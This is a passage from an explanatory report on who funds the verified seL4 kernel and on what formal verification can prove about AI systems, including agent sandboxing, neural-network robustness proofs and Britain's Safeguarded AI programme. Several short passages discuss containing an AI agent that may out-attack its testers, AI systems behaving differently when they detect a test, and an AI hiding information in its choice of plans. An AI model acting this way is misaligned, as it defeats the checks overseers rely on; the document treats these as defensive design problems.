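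HACMS can also be read as an impressive demonstration that found few customers. The kernel has been free since 2014 and flew on a helicopter in 2015, yet in 2025 DARPA held a meeting to "kickstart a new market". Fisher, by then head of the DARPA office that ran the meeting, told the audience that the technology was "tried-and-true" and ready for widespread use. If she was right, immaturity cannot explain why so few had bought it. But DARPA had admitted in its own case study two months earlier that the tools were unpolished, and if they still were, buyers had good reason to wait.

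The evidence for government security work fits a long delay, because the NCSC has funded seL4 and built systems on it. For weapons and civilian products in general, the evidence better fits a missing market, because most of the activity still depends on research grants or on DARPA sharing the bill. The Reaper project offers a simple test of whether that is changing. DARPA's share of the funding should end around mid-2027, and General Atomics and the Air Force will then have to decide whether to keep using the tools with their own money.

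## Who pays to keep seL4 going

Maintaining a finished proof costs money every year, because somebody has to repair the proofs that break when processors and features change. Until 2021 CSIRO, an Australian public research body, employed most of the people who did this for seL4, though by then DARPA and companies supplied most of the money. CSIRO dropped the team that year, and its reasons started a public dispute about how much a free kernel is worth to Australia, which first paid for it.

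### From a start-up to a free kernel

NICTA spun out Open Kernel Labs, which Heiser co-founded, in 2006. Its product, OKL4, developed from L4, an earlier kernel that the research group stopped working on that year. Neither kernel was formally verified. Heiser writes in *There's more to it, Dr Marshall!* (2021) that this older family of kernels ended up on billions of Qualcomm chips and Apple mobile devices. General Dynamics bought the company in 2012 and presumably acquired the rights to seL4 with it. The Australian office later closed.

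In July 2014 General Dynamics and NICTA released seL4 and its proofs under version 2 of the GPL, as Security Affairs reported. The licence lets anyone use and change the kernel without paying, but anyone who distributes a changed version must offer its source code on the same terms. A company can still charge for support or for products built around seL4, but it is unlikely to be able to charge for the kernel itself.

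Customers would still pay for new work. HENSOLDT Cyber paid the Sydney group "several million dollars" over two years for a version of seL4 for RISC-V processors and its proofs, according to seL4 Foundation board minutes (2020). The results were open source, so HENSOLDT's competitors could use them for free.

The group set up the Foundation in April 2020, as a project of the Linux Foundation, to spread such costs more widely. The founding members were Data61, UNSW, HENSOLDT Cyber and three other companies. In CSIRO's announcement (2020), Data61's acting director called cyber security "a core focus" of his organisation, but Data61 stopped supporting the group in May 2021.

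### The decision of May 2021

Data61's managers told staff on 17 May 2021 that, under a new strategy, the unit would concentrate on AI and continue with cyber security only where the two fields overlapped. iTnews' *Data61 dismantles research group behind seL4 secure OS* quotes a CSIRO spokesperson who described the group's field as "mature" and "now well supported outside the organisation". Staff would move to AI projects or lose their jobs. The restructure affected up to 70 people across Data61, while about 100 new positions had recently opened. The government had just set aside A$50 million for a national AI centre within the unit.

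On 3 June a senator asked CSIRO's chief executive, Larry Marshall, why he had stopped funding the team. Marshall replied that the technology was mature and open source, which made it "difficult to see an opportunity to build an industry in Australia". He also regretted an old deal in which, he thought, Qualcomm had paid a one-time fee for the technology. The technology had since gone into two billion mobile devices without earning royalties.

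Those devices ran L4 or OKL4, not seL4, so the figure isn't evidence of demand for a verified kernel. But a royalty of one cent per device would have brought in $20 million, so the head of a research agency might feel that Australia had missed an opportunity. Qualcomm might not have agreed to pay a royalty, though. In *OK Labs Story (8)*, Heiser recalls that Open Kernel Labs competed early on with two French companies, VirtualLogix and Trango. The lost royalties resulted from the terms of one licence, years before seL4 became open source.

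### Heiser's reply

Heiser accepted that seL4 was mature enough to use, but not that the research was finished. In *Trustworthy Systems Research is Done*, he listed what was missing: a way to prove timing guarantees for real-time systems, protection against timing channels, and a proof for multicore processors. Much of this work had no funding. Later events support his view, since Proofcraft proved the real-time version functionally correct only in 2026 and the multicore proof is still unfinished.

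"Well supported" was also an overstatement. The Foundation expected to have about $115,000 for its 2021–22 financial year, according to its April minutes (seL4 Foundation, 2021). At $200,000 per person-year, that would have paid one specialist for about seven months. The group's research contracts were worth far more, but they depended on the people CSIRO was laying off.

*Dishonest and Contradictory* (Heiser 2021) compares what CSIRO told different audiences. CSIRO told unions that it would leave areas that lacked critical mass, were not at the scientific cutting edge "and/or" lacked market demand. Heiser asked how a technology could both lack demand and be well supported by industry. The "and/or" makes the contradiction less certain, because CSIRO may not have meant every criterion to apply to this group. Still, no criterion fits the group well. It had about 20 full-time staff between CSIRO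 and UNSW, even after many departures, and its work on timing channels had won three best-paper awards.

As examples of national benefit, Heiser named Penten, a Canberra company whose seL4-based communication devices the Australian Army used every day, and a defence-funded project to protect critical infrastructure. He also argued that a self-driving vehicle needs protection from hackers however good its AI is, which would make seL4 part of Data61's new strategy. He emailed some of this information to Marshall, who acknowledged it. CSIRO's later written answer to the Senate listed eight kinds of AI and security research without mentioning seL4.

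In *A Story of Betrayal*, Heiser (2022) claims that the decline had started years earlier. Research contracts start and end irregularly, so the group had saved money at NICTA to cover the gaps. He writes that CSIRO took these reserves after the merger and let fixed-term contracts expire when HACMS and other projects ended. The core team lost more than a quarter of its staff between January 2016 and July 2017. The cuts resumed in 2020, when Data61 stopped paying for staff whom UNSW had hired to work on Data61 projects. Data61 also accepted a second year of US Air Force money for the work on timing channels, then returned it a few weeks later.

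This is an angry account from one side. Heiser says documents and witnesses support it, and he waived his privacy so that others could request the records. CSIRO dismissed his formal complaint about the Air Force grant.

### The case for CSIRO

CSIRO had a reasonable case for leaving, though its explanations were inconsistent. An agency that keeps funding all its successes has less to spend on anything new, and by Heiser's own account CSIRO also faced government funding cuts. Twelve years had passed since the original proof, and an external review of Data61 had included comments, apparently about this group, on living off the past. Heiser blames managers for those comments, because they had told speakers to talk only about impact and had cut current research from the group leader's talk.

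The group's outside income was another argument for leaving. If DARPA and companies were already paying for most of the work, they could pay for it at UNSW, where the team had its offices. But that income also meant that CSIRO saved less. Heiser believed that the group earned Data61 more money from outside the Australian taxpayer than any other, though he had no figures for this. Neither his posts nor CSIRO's statements give the group's net cost, so it is unclear how much money the decision freed for AI.

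How CSIRO left is much harder to defend. According to Heiser, CSIRO gave UNSW no warning. It assured industry partners that it would complete their projects while getting rid of the only staff who could do the work. One partner ended a multi-million-dollar project after paying for most of it. The remaining contracts moved to UNSW with the team. A planned handover would have freed the same posts for AI a little later and probably kept more of the staff together.

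### The rescue

The first interest came from abroad. Brookes reported in *China, Singapore line up for dumped CSIRO seL4 team* that the Chinese carmaker Li Auto wanted to take over the whole team and keep it in Australia, and that Singapore's research agency A*STAR was also interested. Less than two weeks after CSIRO's announcement, UNSW's School of Computer Science and Engineering promised to support the team until the end of 2021. In iTnews' *UNSW gives dumped Data61 seL4 research group funding lifeline*, Heiser called the money "a very important buffer" while he looked for new contracts. The group returned to UNSW in July, and Li Auto joined the Foundation instead of buying the team.

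UNSW's money saved the group, but not all of its staff stayed. Heiser (2022) recalls in *TS in 2022* that most members had job offers within days of the announcement, and many accepted. The group lost many of its most skilled operating-system specialists and replaced them partly with an unusually large intake of students and recent graduates. The leaders of the verification work had already left in April 2021 to found Proofcraft.

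Heiser writes that the group had already lost half its staff by the time CSIRO made its announcement. Some of those who left CSIRO kept working on seL4. Proofcraft's founders did so from outside the group, and Peter Chubb, a long-standing colleague who left in the same month, went to UNSW, where Heiser still had enough money to hire him.

### What a free kernel hides from its funder

The owner of a proprietary kernel can count the licences it sells, and a public funder can point to the royalties. Anyone can download seL4 without telling its developers, so its funder learns only of users who choose to announce themselves, and it receives no income from them, however many people benefit. Marshall judged the work by royalties, the chance of a start-up and the prospect of an Australian industry. A free kernel will never earn royalties, and it may do badly on the other two measures even if people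 all over the world depend on it.

Much of the benefit also goes abroad. A proof is worth having if C is less than nv, in the notation used earlier for the 20 vendors. But an agency with a duty to Australian taxpayers will compare C with mv, where m is the number of Australian users, so countries face the same problem as the vendors.

Keeping seL4 proprietary would probably not have solved this. General Dynamics agreed to give the code away two years after it bought Open Kernel Labs, which suggests that it did not expect to earn much from licences. Open release also protected the project in 2021, because UNSW could continue with the same code and proofs without CSIRO's permission, and Proofcraft could start selling its services without buying a licence.

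### Who has paid since

Foreign governments have become the main visible funders. In June 2022, a year after the rescue, UNSW (2022) announced that Britain's NCSC would fund the group. Some of this money went to Proofcraft for proofs about 64-bit Arm and multicore processors, according to Trustworthy Systems. The NCSC was already using seL4 to keep parts of sensitive systems separate. Because it has its own secrets to protect, it does not need royalties to judge whether its money was well spent. It also joined the Foundation in 2022, saying that it supported the kernel's long-term stability, and later paid for a new website and documentation.

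Proofcraft and UNSW also get money from DARPA's PROVERS programme. Trustworthy Systems called the contract "large" in an August 2024 notice but gave no figure. Germany's defence and interior ministries fund Cyberagentur, which announced five contracts for verifiably secure software in January 2025 (Cyberagentur, 2025). Two of them, with Kry10 and PlanV, include further development of seL4.

| Who paid | For what | Amount |
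|---|---|---|
| HENSOLDT Cyber, about 2018–2020 | RISC-V version and its proofs | "Several million dollars" |
| Australian Research Council, from about 2019 | RISC-V integrity proof, timing channels | Not stated |
| US Air Force, from 2019 | Timing channels | Not stated; CSIRO returned the second year's money |
| UNSW, 2021 | Keeping the team together | Not stated |
| NCSC, from 2022 | Proofs for 64-bit Arm and multicore, website, documentation | Not stated |
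| Google, 2022 | Research on a secure general-purpose operating system | Not stated |
| DARPA (PROVERS), from about 2023 | Tools, and proofs for the real-time version on 64-bit Arm | "Large" |
| Cyberagentur, from 2025 | Two projects that extend seL4 | Not stated |
| Foundation members, 2025 | Coordination, support, events | $250,250 |

CSIRO was therefore right that others would pay, although most of these contracts did not exist when it said so. On its website, Trustworthy Systems lists the US Air Force's research laboratories, Cyberagentur, DARPA and the NCSC as current sponsors, and the Australian Research Council only as a recent one. The kernel began with Australian civilian money but now relies largely on other countries' defence and security budgets.

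### What membership fees buy

According to the seL4 Foundation's *Become a Member*, membership funding covers the cost of "maintaining and extending the technology". The Foundation's own budget suggests that it covers only part of that. The figures for 2025 are in the seL4 Foundation's *DRAFT Minutes of the 14th Meeting of the seL4 Board* (2025). Members' fees would bring in $250,250 and the annual conference $48,439. The board planned to spend $453,600, with savings making up the difference:

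| Item | Budget for 2025 |
|---|---|
| Contractors for software and community support | $200,000 |
| Chief executive, coordinator and a reserve for both | $138,600 |
| Conference | $90,000 |
| Computers and infrastructure | $20,000 |
| Contingency | $5,000 |

None of these lines is for new proofs. The infrastructure money helps run the servers that recheck the existing proofs. The contractors may repair some of the proofs that fail, since their work includes handling changes that others propose. Money for larger repairs and extensions must come from elsewhere. At $200,000 per person-year, the membership fees for 2025 would pay one specialist for 15 months. Changing how programs reply to messages once took about a year of work on the proofs.

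Lack of money doesn't fully explain this, because the Foundation started 2025 with $534,431 in the bank. The board had reserved $100,000 for the next piece of verification, but waited to see what other funders would cover before allocating it (seL4 Foundation, 2022). In the budget attached to the seL4 Foundation's *Minutes of the 11th Meeting of the seL4 Board* (2023), the board cut a $25,000 line for further verification or system work to zero and kept $110,000 for Rust language support. Apparently the board leaves the expensive proofs to governments and uses the fees to make the kernel easier to adopt. This is sensible as long as governments keep paying, but the Foundation could not replace their funding for long if they stopped.

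The fees also fell well short of the $359,450 the board had expected for 2025. Premium members pay $100,000 a year for a guaranteed seat on the board, so the loss of one would explain most of the gap. The Chinese chip company Horizon Robotics had a seat in 2023, but its representative is not on the attendance list for 2025.

The Linux Foundation took 9 per cent of the seL4 Foundation's membership fees and required every paying member to join it as well. A company with fewer than 100 employees paid $3,000 to the seL4 Foundation and $5,000 to the Linux Foundation. In *seL4 Foundation Update*, Andronick told users that this was making it harder to attract and keep members. The seL4 Foundation has since become an independent Swiss association. Under the fees she proposed, a company with 21 to 99 employees would pay 4,000 Swiss francs, about $4,900. The association would need 41 members of that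 size to pay for one person-year of proof.

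## What could be proved about an AI system

A government that wanted to repeat seL4's success with AI would first have to decide what to prove. "Verifying AI" can mean proving that the ordinary software around an AI model is correct, that the model's answers have some property, or that the system will not cause harm. seL4 is good evidence that people can verify the ordinary software, but much weaker evidence that they can verify a model's answers or the system's effects.

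### The software around a model

An AI model is a large file of numbers and a comparatively short program that calculates with them. It runs on computers with ordinary operating systems. When a model works as an agent, carrying out tasks on its own, ordinary programs control which files it can read, which passwords and keys it can use, and which internet addresses it can reach. Engineers can apply seL4's methods directly to this kind of software.

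The layout of the HACMS quadcopter would suit an AI agent well, with the agent replacing the camera software inside a Linux partition. One small component outside the partition would hold the keys and use them for the agent without revealing them, and another would forward the agent's network traffic only to approved addresses. seL4's integrity theorem holds whatever program runs in the partition, so nobody would have to understand the model or predict its behaviour. The protection would hold even against an agent that finds attacks better than any tester, unless one of the proof's assumptions is false.

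Those assumptions are harder to meet in data centres. Their servers run many processor cores at once, and seL4's proof for that configuration is unfinished. Large models also run mostly on graphics processors, which can read and write memory directly, and the proofs hold only if no device overwrites the kernel. For now, a verified kernel would probably be easier to use on small separate machines that store keys or filter traffic than on the servers that run the model.

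AI developers blamed some incidents in 2026 on misconfigured test environments, an error that a verified kernel does not prevent. If engineers make the open internet a permitted channel, the kernel will correctly let the agent use it.

Formal verification also works on software that a model has written. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a language model that translates a program from C into Rust. The specification requires the Rust program to do the same thing as the C program and to be free of certain kinds of security flaw. The proof would be about the programs, so nobody would have to trust the model.

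*Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann's 2026 plan for a programme she directs at the British research agency ARIA, makes cyber security the programme's initial focus. Ammann cites HACMS as evidence that verified components can withstand attack on real systems, but admits that proof has scaled poorly to larger systems. She expects AI tools to change this. People would then have to concentrate on checking the specifications and assumptions.

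### Proving how a neural network behaves

Most current AI models are neural networks, which calculate in layers. Each unit in a layer, or neuron, multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers called weights and adds up the results. Many networks then apply a function called ReLU, which changes negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The weights make up most of a network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts until the network does well on examples.

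A kernel's designers can write down what each system call should do. For most networks nobody can write anything comparable, because a person who could define in logic what a picture of a cat looks like would hardly need to train a network to recognise one. Researchers therefore usually prove a more modest property, local robustness. A network is locally robust at an input x₀ if it gives the same output for every input within a distance ε. For a classifier, with f(x) as the class it assigns to x, this means

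f(x) = f(x₀) whenever ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε.

For images, the distance is usually the largest change in any one colour value. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks with ε = 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale, for small images with 3,072 colour values. Each value can fall by one step, stay the same or rise by one step, so there are up to 3^3072 possible images, far too many to test.

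A proof covers them by calculating with ranges. Take a single neuron that computes ReLU(2x₁ − x₂), the input (0.5, 0.2) and ε = 0.1. Then x₁ lies in [0.4, 0.6] and x₂ in [0.1, 0.3]. The sum is smallest when x₁ is as small as possible and x₂ as large as possible:

2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5.

It is largest in the opposite case:

2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1.

Both numbers are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged and the output lies in [0.5, 1.1]. If the network classifies an input as "yes" whenever this output is above 0.4, it classifies every input in the region as "yes". For a network with several layers, the verifier repeats the calculation for each neuron, using the ranges from the previous layer.

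The ranges become less accurate with depth. Add a second neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂), which has a range of [0.5, 0.9], and let the next layer add the two outputs. Adding the ranges gives [1.0, 2.0]. In fact the sum is

(2x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂) = 3x₁,

which lies in [1.2, 1.8]. The calculation went wrong by combining the lowest output of one neuron, which needs x₂ = 0.3, with the lowest output of the other, which needs x₂ = 0.1. The next layer starts from a range that is already too wide and makes the same kind of mistake again, so the excess can multiply from layer to layer.

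Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, replaced a more precise method with simple ranges for some intermediate steps. This moved the final bounds by up to 5.6 in a four-layer network and by up to 792 in a six-layer one. Bounds that wide are still true, but they rarely prove anything useful.

More precise methods keep each bound as a formula in the original inputs, so x₂ would cancel out in the example. They still have to approximate any ReLU whose input might be positive or negative. A verifier can then split the region and bound each part separately. In the example, splitting the range of x₂ in half raises the lower bound from 1.0 to 1.1, and splitting it into quarters raises the bound to 1.15, closer to the true minimum of 1.2. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026)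 describes a leading tool that can process tens of thousands of such parts at once on a graphics processor.

Splitting soon becomes impractical, because halving the range of every colour value would produce 2^3072 parts. Verifiers split more selectively, but the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so every known method that always gives an answer can take exponentially long in the worst case. Even for small networks, some queries run out of time. In the main experiments of *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which allowed 45 seconds of splitting per query, this happened to 1 per cent of queries about a network for small colour images and 5 per cent of queries about a network for taxiing aircraft.

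### The largest verified networks

*Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) reports proofs about image classifiers with 14.4 million to 31.6 million parameters, the largest networks with reported proofs in this line of work. Vorobyov and Ilyushin also completed a proof about a smaller classifier, which sorts images into 100 classes. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters, about 5,500 times as many as the largest of these classifiers.

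Developers enter most of the tools in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of tasks. In 2026 there were eleven teams and 30 sets. The table includes some of the 2026 tasks, which indicate what researchers are trying to prove, not what they have proved.

| Network | Parameters | Property | Status |
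|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 14.4 to 31.6 million | Probably local robustness | Some proofs in 2026 |
| Classifier with 100 classes | About 3.8 million | Local robustness | A proof in 2026 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Same class after changes to between one pixel and all of them | Task |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Local robustness | Task |
| Predictor for a power grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | Power flows and voltages stay close to their limits or within them | Task |
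| Drone controller | 275 | The drone returns to a stable state | Task |

The vision transformers are the most relevant to language models because they use a similar design. To make verification manageable, developers cut the vision transformers to two or three layers and replaced one standard component with a simpler one. These models classified only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly.

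The power grid and drone tasks are closer to a kernel's specification, because engineers can define safe behaviour in physical quantities. But a theorem about the drone's stability also needs a description of how the drone moves. The competition approximates this with another small neural network, so a proof would apply to the approximation.

Local robustness is also much weaker than functional correctness. If a network mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, a proof of local robustness can show only that it makes the same mistake on similar pictures. Each proof covers only inputs close to one example, whereas seL4's theorem covers every request a program can make to the kernel. In text, a small change such as adding "not" to an instruction can reverse its meaning, so users may not want the same answer for all nearby inputs.

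The tools provide less assurance than a proof assistant. In the competition a wrong answer loses 150 points and a right one earns ten, but the organisers generally do not know the right answer in advance, so they accept a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. Many tools also reason as if arithmetic were exact, although computers round numbers. Two people built vibecheck, the tool in second place, in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code. Its results depend on a large new program rather than a small core like Isabelle's.

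### Proving limits on what an AI system does in the world

Nobody has shown how to prove such properties for the largest language models. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the AI researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds called the weights of large models intractable to reason about. Ammann, who supports formal verification, largely agrees with him in her reply to critics, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Under the proposal she defends there, which she wrote with Dalrymple and others, one can check a system's actions before it takes them instead of reasoning about its weights.

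In guaranteed safe AI, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the actions meet the specification according to the world model, or gives an upper limit on the probability that they do not. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing cannot provide such a guarantee, partly because an AI system might behave differently when it detects a test.

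An invented example shows how the parts fit together. An AI system drives a car, and the specification forbids it to hit anything. The world model contains the formula for stopping distance,

d = v²/(2b),

where v is the speed and b is how quickly the brakes slow the car. At 10 metres per second with b = 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 10 metres to stop. If the nearest obstacle is 11 metres away, the verifier lets the car continue. But if the road is wet and b is really 4, the car needs 12.5 metres, so it crashes even though the proof is correct. The HACMS red team made a ground vehicle hit obstacles through an error of this kind.

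A more careful modeller would assume only that b lies between 3 and 6. The verifier would then use the worst case and require 16.7 metres. Ammann calls this a sound over-approximation, meaning that the model may be vague but the truth must lie within its limits. It has the same weakness as the ranges for a neural network. If the model included icy roads, where b = 1, the car would have to stay 50 metres from every obstacle, even on a dry day. A monitor could relax this rule by checking the road surface, but somebody would then have to show that the monitor works.

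Dalrymple and colleagues also give a simple formula for the effect of errors in the model. If the world model is wrong with probability at most δ at each step, a guarantee for n steps holds in the real world with probability at least

(1 − δ)ⁿ.

With δ = 0.001, the figure is about 90 per cent for 100 steps but only 37 per cent for 1,000. Proponents therefore suggest short-term guarantees that the verifier keeps renewing. In one design, the verifier checks only whether a simple backup controller could still bring the system to safety after the next two steps. If it could not, the backup takes over.

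### The critics and their answers

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but they did not prove that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions had failed, and one analysis attributed only about 20 per cent of the risk to software, so even perfect software would have left the other 80 per cent. Removing a fifth of the risk is worth a lot, but on Dickson's argument it does not justify calling the mission "guaranteed safe".

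Dickson's hardest case is biology, where some proponents hope for DNA-making machines that provably cannot produce dangerous sequences. Dickson replies that predicting whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating the human body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

Ammann answers that nobody needs such precision. A machine could refuse any sequence that codes for a protein able to get a virus into a human cell, though this would also block some useful gene therapies. Her rule might stop many viruses, but Dickson had pointed out that somebody could also insert harmful DNA into a cell directly. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that science could support such a check, because it would involve quantum chemistry and biologists do not know what much of the body's genetic material does.

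Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the proposal, describes a simpler plan in a comment on Ammann's reply. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the machine would provably make nothing else. This looks feasible because it turns a question about biology into one about software and hardware. The board would still have to judge which sequences are safe, and the proof would not help with that.

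For a general-purpose system, writing the specification may be even harder than building the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" has no sharp boundary and people disagree about particular cases. To prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, the verifier would need to know what each user would do with the advice. Proving only that the chatbot never gives advice it "believes" to be harmful would require a reliable way to read beliefs from its weights. A simpler measure of harm might work until a powerful system finds actions that satisfy it but still hurt people. The paper's scale for specifications runs up to level 7, a specification of everything people might want in every situation, which nobody is close to writing.

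Ammann's main answer is to limit the method to domains that science understands well, such as electricity grids and supply chains. She does not recommend it for chatbots or for problems that depend on what individual people do. She also corrects Dickson's claim that proponents expect to prove failure rates of zero, since a guarantee can instead cap a risk, for example by limiting the chance that a machine overheats to 1 per cent. The 2024 paper supports her on this.

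However, limiting the method also weakens the case for it. One critic, who had attended the workshop where the paper began, complained under Ammann's reply that advocates describe narrow systems when defending the method's feasibility and powerful general ones when arguing for its importance. The complaint is fair, because a proof about a power grid does not make a general-purpose assistant safe. Ammann argues that protecting such infrastructure would limit the damage that human or AI attackers could do, not that it would make such an assistant safe. Hatfield-Dodds also welcomes verified software, but says it is no substitute for work on AI safety.

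An AI system that may choose among several acceptable plans could use its choice to pass on hidden information. The seL4 team also had to solve this problem for its confidentiality proof. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the AI system's answer is the only correct one, so that the system must either give that answer or decline. Most planning problems have many good answers, so engineers would need a strict rule for choosing one.

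Users would also have to know that the proof applies to the system they are using. Dickson asks how anyone could know this about a chatbot they reach over the internet. Ammann suggests cryptographic certificates and tamper-resistant hardware, so users would have to trust the hardware, as they do with seL4.

Dickson expects AI to help with proofs long before it can help much with models of the world. The worthless crash theorem in the xv6 project partly supports him. Ammann expects AI assistants to find gaps in models and specifications by suggesting counterexamples. The xv6 project also gives her view some support, because failed proofs helped the researchers correct their specifications.

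### How the targets compare with seL4

The seL4 team had a small program, could write its specification, and could change the design whenever it made the proof too hard. AI systems meet these conditions to very different degrees:

| What to prove | Small enough? | Can people write the specification? | Can design and proof develop together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation, key storage, network filters | Yes, if kept apart from large drivers and Linux | Yes | Yes, for new components |
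| A small network that controls a machine | Often | Yes, in physical quantities | Partly, through training |
| The answers of a large language model | No | Only for narrow properties | Not so far |
| Effects in a narrow, well-understood domain | Depends on the world model | Often | Yes, for the verifier |
| Effects of a general-purpose system | No | No agreed definition of harm | Not so far |

Training can do for neural networks some of what redesign did for seL4. One vision transformer's training included a penalty for loose bounds, which should make the finished network easier to verify. But the seL4 team could also explain every line of its code, and it turned many of those explanations into invariants. A trained network's weights come with no such explanations, so a verifier has to work from their values alone.

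The size of the network matters less in guaranteed safe AI. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of code are enough to check a finished proof, however large the system that found it. The hard part is instead the world model. seL4 also needed a model of the Arm processor, but engineers had built that processor to follow a written description, and researchers could test the model against real chips. Even so, a false assumption about caches let the 2026 bug through. A power grid also follows known laws and has written limits, though its operators cannot predict every storm. Nobody has a comparable description of a city or an economy.

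The HACMS geofences were similar to a safety check on an AI system's actions. Position is much easier to specify than harm, but the red team found that even the specification for position didn't fully match what people had wanted.

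## Public money for verifying AI

Britain's Safeguarded AI programme set out in 2024 to prove limits on what AI systems do in the world. By 2026 it had turned to security software with machine-checked proofs, a target much closer to seL4, and planned to hire attackers to try to break the software. The programme has £59 million from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Lewin (2025) reports in *Ex-DARPA director to lead UK moonshot factory ARIA* that Parliament created the agency with DARPA as its inspiration, and that it will receive £1.22 billion between 2027 and 2030.

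ARIA's programmes have to pursue something "unlikely to be achieved without ARIA's intervention". This rule is hard for a programme about AI and proof to meet, because private companies are improving the models that write proofs. ARIA has already cancelled one part of Safeguarded AI because it expected others to do the work anyway.

### The plan of 2024

The first director was David Dalrymple, lead author of the 2024 proposal for guaranteed safe AI. According to Ammann, who succeeded him, Dalrymple's original plan had two aims. He wanted to show that the most advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. He also hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper", which checks proposed actions against a safety specification.

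The plan had three parts:

- **Scaffolding:** a mathematical language for world models, specifications and proofs, with software for working in it.
- **Machine learning:** £18 million for one non-profit organisation to develop the AI capabilities that the gatekeeper needed.
- **Applications:** trials in fields such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications.

The first awards went largely to theory. Ammann's programme lists 22 projects on the mathematical language, most at universities. Seven have closed. Many use category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how structures fit together. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the projects should together produce one definition of the language, about as long as a dissertation.

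Teams in the applications part began by working more closely with users. The start-up HASH, for example, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, then built mathematical models of the processes they described.

### Why ARIA dropped the machine-learning team

ARIA paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals for the £18 million. It then cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November, Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the capabilities he had planned to pay for would soon arrive "by default".

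Dalrymple told two colleagues that he would probably select no team. One of them, ARIA's chief technology officer, suggested stopping immediately, and Ilan Gur, then the chief executive, agreed. The decision followed ARIA's rule of funding only what others would not, but the agency lost most of the benefit of the proposals it had already paid for.

ARIA later also cancelled the second phase of the applications part. Dalrymple's team had wanted to demonstrate a safer way to offer powerful AI than a general-purpose chatbot. That demonstration would have mattered most if companies were still deciding whether to release such AI widely. Ammann writes on the programme page that events had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. Existing application projects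 could finish, but the programme's main focus moved to cyber security.

Kathleen Fisher, who started HACMS, became ARIA's chief executive in February 2026, but this turn towards her old subject began under Gur. By the November interview, Dalrymple had chosen a verified firewall as his leading idea for a demonstration, and he cited HACMS as evidence that it could work. ARIA had already announced Fisher's appointment, but she had not taken up the post. The new plan and the call for proposals appeared after she arrived, and it is unclear from ARIA's published account whether she influenced their details.

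ARIA also claimed too much for HACMS when it announced her appointment. It dated the helicopter flight under attack to 2014, but Little Bird first flew with seL4 in 2015 and flew with malware on board in February 2017. ARIA also said that some of the world's largest technology companies now use the programme's "formal-methods blueprint", but Amazon, the best-documented case, had strong reasons of its own to adopt formal methods.

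### The tools in the new plan

Ammann's May 2026 plan moves the £18 million to the scaffolding, which she renames "tooling". She argues that AI agents now write software much faster than people can check it, and that today's proof assistants suit people better than large groups of agents.

The tools would store programs, specifications and proofs as structured objects in a shared database instead of as text files. An agent could add a theorem only with a proof that the database had checked. Each agent would work on its own copy, so thousands of attempts could run in parallel, and the database would keep failed attempts so that others could learn from them. Ammann compares the ambition with that of the relational model of 1970, which most business databases still use.

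The tools should also handle physical systems, where a complete proof may be hard to find but a short certificate may be easy to check. Suppose a controller halves a drone's distance x from its target at every step. The function

V(x) = x²

is a certificate that the drone approaches the target, because V falls from x² to x²/4 at each step and is zero only at the target. Nobody has to examine the drone's possible paths one by one. For a controller that contains a neural network, finding a suitable V can be very difficult. Ammann would leave that search to AI and use a small, trusted program to check the answer.

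Other projects address the work that people still have to do. Some teams are designing ways to show reviewers the hidden assumptions and unusual cases in a specification, where the xv6 researchers had found their most serious mistakes. Social scientists are studying how people affected by a system could agree on what risk to accept from it. A proof assistant can check whether a power grid meets a limit on blackouts, but the public or its representatives have to choose the limit.

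Ammann had committed all the money for tools by May 2026. The programme ends in late 2027, which leaves outside users little time to try the tools before the funding stops.

### £20 million for verified security software

On 20 May 2026 Ammann's programme invited teams to build important security software and prove its main properties, with AI doing much of the work. The call offers £20 million. Three to six "blue teams" would each receive about £2.5 million to £3.5 million, and one red team would receive £2 million to £3 million to attack what they build. Six blue teams at the highest rate would cost £21 million, which exceeds the budget even without the red team, so ARIA will have to fund fewer teams or smaller projects.

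ARIA expects each blue team to have only two to four people and to spend up to £200,000 on computing in each eight-week cycle. The programme can fit about seven cycles, so computing could cost each team £1.4 million, or 40 to 56 per cent of its funding. The published cost estimates for seL4 cover only people's time.

One suggested project concerns WireGuard, a system for encrypted connections between computers. Companies often use it to decide which devices can reach their internal networks. The team would verify the software that gives each device its keys and its list of permitted contacts. If C(d) is the list for device d, the central requirement could be

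e is in C(d) exactly when the policy allows d to contact e.

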